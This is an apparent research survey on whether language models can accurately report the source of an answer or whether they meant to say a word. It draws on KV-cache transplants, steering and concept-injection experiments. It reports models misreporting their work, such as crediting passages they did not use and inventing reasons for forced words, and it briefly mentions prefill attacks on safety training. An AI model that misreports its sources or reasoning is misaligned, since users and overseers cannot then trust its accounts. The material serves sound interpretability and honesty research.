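Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, do not try to make the model forget. They check whether it already recalls the outcome. They give Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their measure, the lookahead propensity, is the probability it gives to the first two answers combined:

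LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means that the model picks a direction, whether right or wrong, and a value near 0 means that it answers "unknown". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after news of a large government loan, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". The shares rose by as much as 318 per cent that day.

Gao and colleagues then test whether this recall affects forecasts. In a separate prompt, the model reads a headline and judges whether the news is good, bad or neutral for the share price. A regression relates the next day's return to the forecast, the LAP and the product of the two:

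return = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (forecast × LAP) + error

A positive β₃ means the forecasts are more informative when the model recalls more. In 91,357 cases from 2012 to 2023, a one-step improvement in the forecast, such as from neutral to good, was associated with a return 0.14 percentage points higher when LAP was 0 and 0.30 points higher when it was 1. The researchers found a similar but weaker effect when the model forecast investment from company earnings calls.

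In 2024, after the model's training data ended, LAP fell almost to zero. The forecasts from headlines still predicted returns, so they did not depend entirely on recalled outcomes. β₃ was no longer significant, as Gao and colleagues expected, but this only weakly supports their explanation because LAP hardly varied that year. The days the model remembers also tend to have dramatic news, when headlines may predict the next day's price better even without recall. The test detects lookahead bias but does not measure how much of a forecast comes from it.

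The best comparison would be the same model trained only on earlier data, but training one is usually too expensive. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, approximate it with two small models, one trained on information to keep and the other on information to forget. As the large model writes, they adjust its score for each possible next token:

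adjusted score = large model's score + α × (score from "keep" model − score from "forget" model)

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment. If the "forget" model gives a token a much higher probability than the "keep" model does, the method makes that token less likely. The method greatly reduced Gemma 3 27B's recall of company takeovers, but it can become unstable when the small models use a different answer format from the large one. It also provides only an estimate of what an earlier model would have written.

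## Whether an answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge

Suppose the user pastes in the archive caption before asking when the library opened, and the model answers 1958. It could have taken the date from the caption or learned it in training, and the answer would look the same either way. If the user asks which it was, the model's reply is a source report.

To test how models produce such reports, Afendulev and colleagues changed the KV cache after a model had answered but before anyone asked about the source. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that a model can use trace reading to report what it knew earlier.

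### Four kinds of document

In the main experiments, the model sees a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?" Its instructions are to use a relevant document even if it contradicts what the model knows, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge. After the model answers, the experimenters ask where the answer came from, and the model has to choose between the document and its own knowledge.

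| Document | Example | Answer | Expected source report |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fact | The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Document |
| False fact | The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Document |
| Irrelevant fact | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Own knowledge |
| Neutral sentence | Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Own knowledge |

The researchers started with 155 facts of eight kinds, including capitals, chemical symbols and book authors. They tested four open models, OLMo-3-7B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. All the documents for a given fact had the same number of tokens, so every later token had the same position in each run, and the researchers could copy its cached entries between runs.

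They kept only the runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected source report. Between 92 and 100 per cent of runs qualified, except for OLMo-3-7B with irrelevant facts, where only 81 to 82 per cent did, mainly because the model sometimes refused to answer.

If the model re-reads the document, changing the document after the answer should change the report. If it recomputes, the report should depend only on the answer and the weights. If it reads a trace, the report should depend on the cached entries for the question and answer.

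### Changing the document after the answer

To test whether a model re-reads the document when it reports where its answer came from, the researchers gave it a document saying that the capital of France was Tokyo, and it answered "Tokyo". They then deleted the document's cached entries or replaced them with those of an irrelevant fact, but kept the entries for the question and answer. No eligible report changed in any of the four models. The researchers also tried the reverse, swapping in a document that named Paris after a model had answered "Paris" from memory. The model still reported that the answer came from its own knowledge.

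The models quoted the new documents correctly whenever the researchers asked, so they could read them. Deleting a document was a slightly less clean test than replacing it, because Qwen3-32B sometimes reconstructed the missing document from its own answer.

These results may reflect how transformers use text in general. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models an order's status and a rule that a customer could cancel the order only if it was pending. When Li updated the cached entries for the status and left the later ones alone, the models acted on the old status. The status entries accounted for less than 1 per cent of the decision. The models had already stored the conclusion in the entries for later tokens, often punctuation and line breaks.

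The finding changed when the models could reason in writing first. Updating only the status then corrected the decision in an 8-billion-parameter model, because the model re-read the status. A model that reasons before reporting its source might likewise re-read the document, but Afendulev and colleagues did not test this.

### Transplanting the question and answer

The researchers next took two runs in which the model had answered "Paris". In the first, the model had read the sentence about snow and credited its own knowledge. In the second, it had read that Paris was the capital and credited the document. The researchers replaced the first run's cached entries for the question and answer with those from the second, then asked the model where its answer came from.

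The model now attributed its answer to the document, although the only document it had was about snow. Every eligible report matched the transplanted entries, in all four models and in both directions. No report changed when the researchers copied a run's own entries back into it or used entries from a run with the same kind of document.

Recomputing can't explain this, because the answer and the weights stayed the same. Recomputing combined with re-reading can't explain it either, because a model doing both would have found no "Paris" in the document and credited its own knowledge.

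The same pattern appeared with longer passages adapted from Wikipedia paragraphs in the DynamicQA dataset. Transplants made 97.2 to 100 per cent of the reports follow the donor run. At least 98.4 per cent of the reports that credited the document still did so after a false paragraph was deleted or replaced.

Most of the effect came from the question. On the short facts, copying only the question's entries moved 75 to 100 per cent of reports in three of the models, while copying only the answer's entries moved at most 3 per cent. In OLMo-3.1-32B, in one direction, the question's entries alone moved just 30 per cent of reports and the answer's entries none, but together they moved all of them. The researchers counted the formatting tokens just before the answer as part of the question, and the model computes the first word of its answer at the last of these tokens, so these results don't establish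 that the trace exists before the model answers.

### Steering the cached values

A transplant replaces everything in the cached entries. To find the part that matters, Afendulev and colleagues compared the average cached values from runs with a true fact and runs with an irrelevant one. The difference gives a direction at each layer, which they added or subtracted after the model had answered:

new value = old value ± α × (average with true fact − average with irrelevant fact)

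They fitted the directions on some kinds of fact and tested them on others, using only the two smaller models. With α = 3, steering reversed 98.9 to 100 per cent of reports across the four kinds of document. Random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1 per cent. In the main conditions, the models could still repeat their answer and quote the document after steering, so steering had not simply made them unable to use the conversation.

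An α of 3 is three times the natural difference between the two kinds of run. At α = 1, steering changed between 0 and 43 per cent of reports, depending on the model and document. This leaves open whether the model normally relies on these directions or only responds to strong steering along them.

A further experiment used differences of natural size. The researchers also fitted directions for the keys, then copied only the part of the donor's keys and values that lay along the fitted directions. This changed 97.9 per cent of reports in OLMo-3-7B and all of them in Qwen3-8B. When they transplanted everything except that part, the share of changed reports fell from 100 per cent to 1.1 per cent in OLMo-3-7B and 0 per cent in Qwen3-8B. When they instead left out a different part that covered about as much of the difference between runs, at least 94.7 per cent of reports still changed. The fitted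 directions covered only 12 to 16 per cent of the difference in values and 25 to 36 per cent of the difference in keys, so a small part of the cached state accounts for nearly the whole effect.

### Changing which source the model uses

In these tests the researchers intervened after the model had finished its answer. They also applied the same value directions, without refitting them, while the model read the question and wrote its answer. The document gave a false answer such as "Tokyo", so they could tell from the model's answer whether it came from the document or from the model's own knowledge.

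The researchers always steered the models against their instructions. When the models were told to use the document, steering towards memory made OLMo-3-7B switch to the answer it knew in 71 per cent of cases and Qwen3-8B in 51 per cent. When they were warned that the document might contain errors, steering towards the document made them switch to its answer in 85 and 73 per cent of cases respectively. Steering in random directions caused a switch in at most 4 per cent of cases, except in the comparison with steering OLMo towards the document, where it did so in 24 per cent.

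The directions that control the report can therefore also influence which source the model uses. This is consistent with the report drawing on a state involved in that choice, but the steering was again stronger than the natural difference (α = 2).

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) told models either that grass was "definitely purple" or that there was an "unverified rumor" that it was, and found the direction in the models' activations that distinguished confident claims from doubtful ones. Swapping the natural values along this direction between matching prompts reproduced 30 to 68 per cent of the claim's effect on which source the model followed. But in questions about countries and US states, a direction that identified the authority of a claim almost perfectly had little effect when they changed it at a single layer. The size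 of a direction's effect at natural strength therefore has to be tested separately from how well it identifies a claim's authority.

### Whether the document was available or used

Afendulev and colleagues do not determine whether the trace indicates that the model took its answer from the document or only that a relevant document was present.

If a document gives a false answer and the model repeats it, the model must have used the document. If the document is about something unrelated to the question, such as snow, the model can't have taken the answer from it. But if the document says that Paris is the capital of France and the model already knows this, nobody knows which source produced the answer. The eligibility filter still treats "the document" as the expected report in this case.

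The main transplants depend on this uncertain case because they require runs with identical answers but different reports. Here, that means pairing a true fact with an irrelevant or neutral document. The researchers also used true facts to fit the steering directions. Their experiments show that cached state determines the report, but not that the report is true.

The trace could also contain a simpler clue, a record that the question and document share a name. All the true and false facts about France mention France, while the irrelevant facts and neutral sentences do not, so this record would be enough to produce the expected reports.

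van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B relies heavily on such matches when it decides whether to add a citation. They gave the model either a relevant document, such as one naming the capital of Uganda, or a distractor, and copied activations between the two runs. The word "Uganda" in the question was the same in both, but copying the activations at that word could be enough to restore or remove the citation. The activations at the answer itself were not among the most decisive, although one would expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it.

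A document that mentions France but not its capital would help separate these explanations. If a model answered "Paris" and credited that document, its report would be based on the name "France" appearing in both the question and the document.

In another approach, Afendulev and colleagues kept the false document in both runs and changed only the instructions. The model answered "Tokyo" from the document in one run and "Paris" from memory in the other. They fitted a direction to this difference, after subtracting the instructions' effect with an irrelevant document. Applying the direction to the answer's values at α = 3 removed 31 to 100 per cent of the reports that credited a document. It was much less effective at producing such reports, with rates of 23 and 38 per cent in OLMo and under 3 per cent in Qwen. Because the two runs gave different answers, the direction could partly reflect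 the answer rather than its source.

### What the filter leaves out

The eligibility filter makes sense in an experiment about causes, because if the model starts with a known answer and report, the researchers can attribute any change to their edit. But it also means the 100 per cent figure for transplants applies only to runs in which the model had already given the expected report. Unexpected reports might have a different cause, for instance if a model didn't use its cached state and guessed from the wording of the answer.

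The filter also means that these results don't measure accuracy. A high pass rate shows that the models usually gave the expected report in an easy setting, with a one-sentence document, instructions about which source to prefer, and a single wording of the source question.

### How accurate source reports are in ordinary use

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) checks the accuracy of a model's report of what it relied on by removing the information and asking again. The model first answers a question that includes a user's suggested answer, and ends its reply with a line naming what it relied on. It then answers the question four times without the suggestion. If the model agreed with the suggestion but gives the same answer at most once in those four tries, the suggestion counts as influential. If it gives that answer at least three times, the suggestion counts as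 having made no difference.

The score is balanced accuracy, which averages how often the model credits influential suggestions and how often it leaves out the others. Random guessing gives 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, and nine of them credited only 1 to 31 per cent of influential suggestions.

The other two models named the user much more often. GPT-5 mini credited 71 per cent of influential suggestions but also 65 per cent of those that made no difference, which gives a d' of about 0.2. GPT-5.5's rates were 55 and 23 per cent, for a d' of about 0.9.

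These low scores are compatible with the transplant results because the two studies define a correct report differently. Suppose a model that already knows the capital of France reads in a document that it is Paris, then answers "Paris". Afendulev and colleagues expect the model to credit the document, but under Zhou and colleagues' test that is a mistake, because the model would have given the same answer without it. A report can therefore depend entirely on a trace of what the model read and still be wrong about whether the model needed the document to answer.

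Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on their own answers, changing only the final line to match the result of the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training on shuffled labels left it at chance, so the models had learned more than the format. They also trained a model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, which raised balanced accuracy to 0.74 in the reasoning but left it at 0.50 in the final line. They do not claim that their models introspect. A trained model could be estimating whether it would have known the answer, which is a form of recomputing.

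Models most often report their sources to users as citations. Many products search for relevant passages, give them to a model and ask it to cite them as it answers. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested these citations by changing a date or another number throughout the passages and asking the question again. If the model still gave the original value, the researchers counted the claim as coming from the model's memory.

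Across six small and medium-sized models, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the claims came from memory. The four larger models cited a passage for 89 to 100 per cent of these claims, about as often as they did for claims that came from the passages. The cited passages had been edited and no longer contained the values that the models gave.

Qwen2.5 7B answered from memory 4.6 per cent of the time when the researchers moved a date in the document by two to five years, and 16.3 per cent of the time when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. An implausible date seems to make the model rely more on its own knowledge, so these rates may not apply to unedited passages.

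A few matching words can also redirect a citation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they copied four words of this answer into a summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still there. This moved 9 to 15 per cent of Qwen2.5 7B's citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3 per cent on a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for correct answers were no more reliable.

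Here the edit came before the model read the question, so it changed both the visible text and the cached state. The experiment therefore doesn't show which of the two the model used to choose its citation.

### Reading the source without asking the model

Researchers can also train a probe to identify an answer's source from the model's activations, without relying on the model's report. This requires examples whose source is known. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, created them from Wikipedia passages by making sure that only one source was available. They first checked whether a model could produce a name without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so that the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so that the model had to read it.

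The best probes used the activations at the last token of the name and scored 0.95 to 0.96 on a measure that averages performance on the two sources, where 1 means every label is right. At the first token of the reply, before the full name had appeared, the best scores were 0.92 to 0.93. Classifiers given only the passage text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording revealed the source of some answers but not most.

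A simpler version of the probe, without retraining, was 92 to over 99 per cent accurate on two other sets of questions. One set always came with a passage and the other never did, so the probe could have succeeded just by detecting the passage. Brink and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant passages to questions the models could answer from memory, and the probe still labelled 92 per cent of the answers as recalled. It did worse when the irrelevant passage contained the answer, scoring 0.72, and scored 0.77 to 0.81 when the passage contradicted what the model knew.

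The method works best when the answer is a specific name. Each model needs its own probe and may need a new one after further training.

Other methods measure something related to an answer's source rather than the source itself. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared activations with and without a document in nine models, and reached AUROC values of 0.71 to 0.95. But its labels were based on the document's date and recorded whether the document was likely to have been in the training data. A model can read a document that it has seen before, so such a label does not show whether a particular answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. On another dataset, the method performed at chance.

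Abbas and colleagues instead compared the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages. This separated remembered claims from the rest with an average AUROC of 0.79, while probabilities measured only with the passages present did not separate them. The comparison mostly detected whether the model knew the value, rather than whether it had answered from memory. Qwen2.5 7B could produce 220 of the values without any passage, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of them. On these 220 claims, the AUROC fell to 0.65. Abbas and colleagues did not test probes on activations, which might contain information that the output probabilities lack.

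Activations can also indicate which of two documents a model followed. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.934 for this when the documents contradicted each other. That score does not measure whether the model tells the user about the contradiction.

Probes have the same problem as source reports when the document and the model's knowledge agree. Brink and colleagues' probe attributed 87 per cent of such answers to the document, which shows that the probe does more than detect whether the model knows a fact, but there was no independent label to check these attributions against. If the archive caption gives the date as 1958 and the model also learned that date in training, both the probe and the model's own report would probably attribute the answer to the caption, even though the model might have given the same date without it.

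## Whether the model meant to say it

The user might also ask about the date 1962, "Did you mean to write that, or was it a slip?" Language models can produce something like a slip. The transcript can contain 1962 when the model favoured 1958, either because the random draw picked 1962 or because another person placed it in the model's turn as a prefill.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested whether models asked if they meant to say something answer by consulting a record of what they were about to write. Lindsey uses "intention" narrowly, to mean a model's internal representation of the output it predicts.

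### A word the model did not choose

In the experiment, Anthropic's model Claude reads a short sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and has to say at once which word it thinks of. The experimenter fills in Claude's answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually replies that it was an accident, which is correct.

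Anyone who reads the transcript could say the same, because bread has nothing to do with clocks. To find out whether Claude relies on more than the text, Lindsey injected the concept of bread into its activations while it read the sentence. The injected direction was Claude's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", minus the average for 100 other words. The transcript was unchanged, but Claude now tended to say it had meant the word.

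Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentence and word and measured the apology rate, the share of replies in which Claude disowned the word. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. The conditions were no injection, injection of the matching concept, and injection of an unrelated one. The result for each model is

reduction = lower apology rate of the two comparison conditions − apology rate with the matching concept

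Suppose a model disowns 45 of the 50 words without an injection, 40 with an unrelated concept injected and 20 with the matching one. The reduction is 40 − 20 = 20 words, or 40 percentage points. It is measured from the lower comparison rate to exclude any effect that all injections would have.

An injection could also have garbled the sentence so badly that "bread" became a sensible response, so Lindsey measured how often Claude could still copy the sentence correctly under the same injections. In another control, Lindsey made the injection later, while Claude read the question about whether it had meant the word. The later injection did not have a similar effect, though it should have if thinking about bread simply made Claude more willing to accept the word.

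In Claude Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest when the concept was injected slightly over halfway through the model. In Lindsey's other injection tests, where Claude had to notice or name an injected concept, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through. Injecting at that layer had no useful effect on the apology rate. Lindsey concludes that models have several separate mechanisms for reporting on their states.

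Of the nine public Claude models in the study, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many of the others showed smaller ones. Each model's result is its largest reduction across layers and five injection strengths. Picking the largest from so many settings favours lucky results, so some of the small effects could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show that more capable models are better at this, because the models differ in training as well as ability.

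When Claude accepted the word, it often invented a reason for having thought of it, even though the experimenter had supplied it. In one case Claude began to justify "bread", found the justification bizarre and backed away from it. The injection therefore affects whether Claude says it meant the word, but gives no reason to trust Claude's explanation of why.

### Old intention or new prediction

The words stayed the same and the injection was over by the time Claude replied, so its answer depended on cached state, and re-reading the text cannot explain the result. It is harder to rule out that Claude worked out afresh which word the sentence would have brought to mind. To do that, it would have to attend to the cached entries for the sentence, which now contain the injected concept, so it would arrive at "bread" without consulting any earlier prediction.

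The layer finding is some evidence against the idea that Claude judges the forced word by generating a new answer. When Lindsey let Claude name a word freely, it named the injected concept most reliably after an injection two thirds of the way through its layers. If Claude generated the new answer in the same way, an injection at that layer should have made it accept the forced word. But Claude would also have to compare the new answer with the forced one, and an injection so late may leave too few layers for that. The experiment shows that Claude uses state from before the forced word, but not that this state is a finished prediction.

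### Replacing the question after the answer

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for the same kind of comparison in an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. They told the model there was a 50 per cent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. It had to answer the user's question, examine its answer for signs of a prefill, and end with "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

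The researchers wrote eight pairs of questions on subjects such as food, sport and philosophers. One question in each pair left the topic open, as in "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The other named a topic, such as haggis, and had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could replace the cached keys and values for one question with those for the other.

| Aim | Question the model read | Its answer | Cached question put in afterwards | Verdict without the swap | Verdict with the swap |
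|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause a false alarm | Think of a food | A food it chose freely | Describe haggis | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| Hide a real prefill | Think of a food | Begins with the prefill "Haggis is" | Describe haggis | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The swap worked even when the researchers made it just before the model examined its finished answer. They did not change the cached entries for that answer.

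The swap produced false alarms in all eight domains. A domain counted if the swap worked at any of the moments they tried, and a swap at the earliest moment worked in only five. For the opposite test, they used the five domains where a short prefill reliably led to detection. Before the swap, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards, it was below 0.01 in four domains and 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

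Asvin G. and Lindsey infer that the model stores its choice of topic in the entries for the user's question and compares it with the answer. They also found independent evidence that the model settles on a topic early. When they sampled 50 answers to each open question, the chat-trained Llama's answers covered far fewer topics than those of the same model before chat training.

But the two cached questions also contain different words. After the swap, the model has the cached entries for a request to describe haggis, followed by an answer about another food. A reader would find that answer suspicious without knowing what the writer intended. Likewise, an answer about haggis looks natural after a request to describe haggis. The swap may therefore have changed which question the model re-read without changing any stored intention.

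Lindsey's earlier experiment avoids this problem because the injected and uninjected runs have the same sentence. In a similar control for Llama, the experimenter would give the model the same open question in two runs and, in one of them, steer it towards haggis while it reads the question. If copying the question's entries from the steered run still changed the verdict, the question's wording could not be the cause. The experimenter should also ask the model to repeat the question after the swap, to check which question it now reports.

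The model's stated reasons are again poor evidence of how it reached its verdict. In one published transcript with a prefill and no swap, Llama justified its correct verdict by saying that its first sentence sounded more poetic than usual, but the instructions had suggested looking for changes of style. The swaps reversed the verdicts without changing the answer's style, so style was probably not the deciding factor in those cases.

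### A signal in the model's own predictions

Llama's predictions also differ on its own writing when nobody asks about it. A chat-trained model's predictions have much lower entropy when it continues its own replies than when it continues ordinary web text. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text. For comparison, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

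Web text differs from chat replies in many ways, so they also had five models read one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The version of Llama without chat training did not show this pattern. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with around 70 billion.

Part of the explanation is surprise, written S, which is −log p for a token to which the model had given probability p. If a model has entropy H before it reads a token, and ΔH is the change in entropy afterwards, then approximately

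ΔH / H = a × (S − H) / H + β

A token drawn from the model's own predictions has an average surprise of H, the entropy of those predictions. A token more surprising than this makes the next prediction less certain, and a less surprising one makes it more certain. The strength of this effect, a, was similar with and without chat formatting. The number β was close to zero for web text but strongly negative in a chat, where the model became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Steering along activation directions that track surprise raised or lowered the entropy.

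A prefill on an unexpected topic also affects this signal. The model's predictions had higher entropy when "Haggis is" followed the open question than when it followed the request to describe haggis. So the model might reach its verdict by reading the surprise recorded at the prefilled words. That would be a simple form of trace reading, with the result of the check stored in advance.

The late swap is evidence against this account. Before the swap, the model had processed every word of the answer with the original question in its context, and any record of surprise was already in the answer's entries. The researchers did not change those entries, so a verdict based on them alone should have stayed the same.

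In a further test, Asvin G. and Lindsey calculated the difference, at each layer, between what attention would produce with the original question's entries and with the replacements. They split this difference into the part along the directions for surprise and entropy, and the remainder. Adding only the first part did not change the verdict, while adding only the remainder had the full effect of the swap. Surprise could still be present in directions they did not identify, and they ran these tests on only one model.

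The results suggest that Llama makes the comparison when it has to give a verdict, using state it stored earlier. This doesn't fit neatly under either trace reading or recomputing, because Llama forms a new judgment from stored state. It also means that a model can react to a prefill in its predictions and still give the wrong verdict about it, or give the right verdict without reacting. Explaining how one model produces these verdicts does not establish how accurate they are across many models and kinds of text.

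### Labels computed from activations

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for an experiment to count as evidence of introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, meaning that the answer must not be inferable from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations, much as Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation requires.

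They first applied the condition of privileged access to a design from *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). The method resembles neurofeedback, in which people watch a reading of their own brain activity and learn to recognise or change it. The researchers choose a direction in a model's activations, measure how far each of many sentences moves the model along it, and sort the sentences into two groups. The model sees sentences labelled by group and has to predict the label of a new one.

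In one version, the direction comes from a probe that separates accounts of wrongdoing from harmless ones. A model could do well by noticing that the labels follow the morality of the sentences, so Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The new direction was arbitrary but still a real feature of the activations, and a model with general access to its own states could in principle learn to report it. With up to about 500 examples, Llama 3.1 8B did hardly better than it would have by always giving the more common label. Llama 3.1 70B and a Qwen model gave similar results.

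The models may still have some access to their internal activity. Li and colleagues had already found that models do better with directions that have a clear meaning and account for more of the variation in their activations. They concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity, and the shuffled direction may lie outside that part. But the results with meaningful directions are weak evidence of introspection if the meaning of the sentences alone can produce them.

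Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, where models had to report how strongly they held each of two conflicting beliefs, one from their training and one from the prompt. The models chose the right one of three labels 42 to 54 per cent of the time. A classifier given only two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 48 to 57 per cent of the time, although it had no access to the conflict inside the model.

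### Detecting an injected thought

Concept injection meets the first condition, because the experimenter changes the model's state without changing the text. In the best-known version, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

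Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The public Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract concepts such as justice and betrayal. It detected random directions only when they were about four times as strong as the usual injections, and it then reported 9 in 100.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of its coherent replies, but named the right concept in only 1 to 14 per cent. For Llama, the ranges were 4 to 32 per cent and 1 to 13 per cent. In trials with no injection, 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama, neither model reported one.

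"Apple" made up 75 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 per cent. The wrong guesses were generally common, concrete and pleasant words with no apparent relation to the injected concept. If the models had partial access to the content, one would expect more near misses, such as "ocean" for "river".

When the researchers stopped injecting before Qwen began its reply, it detected injections about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at the middle and later layers. Right answers also tended to appear later in the reply than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened, and name the right concept mainly because the injection pushes them towards it as they write.

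Even detection needs careful controls. At many layers, an injected Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. The researchers therefore focused on settings where it reported its own injections more often than another model's. At one of these settings, it still said in 29 per cent of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked the original question, about its own injection, than when asked any of these others, so the injection did more than make it agree with strange suggestions.

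### Injected or merely unusual

A model that reports an injection might be reacting only to something odd about its present state. In Lindsey's experiment, every state with an injection was unusual and no other state was, so the model would give the same answers either way.

Singh and colleagues tried to separate them by using the prompt's text to put the model in an unusual state. They began some prompts (the "gaslight condition") with a long passage insisting that the model was obsessed with a certain concept and must bring it into everything. They then asked the model whether a thought had been injected, someone had manipulated the prompt, or nothing had happened.

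These results are for Llama 3.1 70B when the instructions were formatted as a conversation. Fewer than 1 per cent of its replies were invalid.

| What the researchers did | Model said "nothing" | Model said "injected thought" | Model said "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Added the obsessive text | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Llama reported interference in 78 per cent of the injection trials, but was almost equally likely to give either explanation. When it reported interference, it attributed it to an injection 52 per cent of the time after a real injection and 38 per cent of the time after the obsessive text. This is slight evidence that it could tell the two apart, but the results varied a good deal between concepts, so the difference may not mean much.

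With plainer instructions, the model performed near chance and tended to answer "injected thought". Qwen3 32B mostly said that nothing had happened. Both models had seemed to do much better when the only choices were an injection or nothing, although they also called the obsessive text an injection. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which generally did worse, reported an injection in 36 per cent of cases with a real injection, 33 per cent of cases with the obsessive text and 20 per cent of untouched cases.

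The models' failure on the obsessive text is odd, because a reader with no access to their activations could see that someone had manipulated the prompt. The failure may reflect how well these models follow an unfamiliar task more than their access to internal states. In the main version of the test, Llama's best results also came from injections at layer 2 of about 80, very close to the input. An injection that early is similar to a change to the words, so the two could be hard to distinguish. Lindsey's injections worked best much deeper in the model.

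Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models are unable to introspect. They could not test Claude with injections, and they expect that training could teach models to tell the two kinds of interference apart. But passing the test would not satisfy their second condition. They imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would have privileged access and might be very accurate, but it would not represent the state as its own.

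Part of the disagreement is about what introspection is. On some philosophical accounts, a mind knows its own states by scanning them or by having thoughts about them. On others, it infers its states much as it infers other people's, or it answers "do I believe this?" by considering whether the thing is true. Singh and colleagues criticize claims that models introspect by scanning. Lederman and Mahowald are willing to say a model introspects when it detects an injection, even if it can't say what was injected.

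### The objections and the intention test

None of these critics ran Lindsey's test with the forced word, and their objections affect it to different degrees.

The objection to the labelling studies was that the text was enough to predict the labels. It doesn't apply to Lindsey's test, because the text was the same whether or not Claude accepted the word, and only the injection differed.

The idea that models detect any unusual state also explains little here. A model that only detected something odd should be more likely to call the word an accident after an injection, but Claude became less likely to do so. The test also doesn't depend on whether a model can tell an injection from a manipulated prompt. If a prompt full of references to bread leads a model to say "bread", the model was still about to say that word.

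A signal without content also cannot explain why the matching concept had more effect than an unrelated one. This is compatible with what Lederman and Mahowald found, because their models had to name the concept, while Claude already had the word and only had to check whether it fitted. People, too, often recognise a name they could not have recalled. The injection had also ended before Claude replied, so it was not directly pushing Claude towards any particular words by then.

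In one version of their experiment, Lederman and Mahowald also ran something close to a forced-word test, replacing the model's opening "Ok" with the name of a concept, such as "Bread". Without an injection, neither model took the odd word as a sign that someone had injected a thought. With an injection, the word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct names rose from 6 to 24 per cent, while its detection rate rose by at most 11 points at any layer. An odd word in the transcript therefore doesn't automatically make a model report interference. Claude disowned such words when asked whether it had meant them, which fits the idea that models make the comparison on demand.

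The demand for second-order computation is much harder to meet. Lindsey suggests that attention could do the checking by comparing a representation of the word in the transcript with the prediction stored just before it. Such a mechanism would be useful for ordinary text prediction, where it helps to know how predictable the text has been so far. It might also help a model resist users who insert words into its turn to get around its safety training. But the mechanism detects a mismatch between a word and an earlier state, and it need not represent that state as the model's own intention. The model could then say "that was an accident" because people commonly say so when a word doesn't fit. Llama's verdicts about prefills could arise in the same way.

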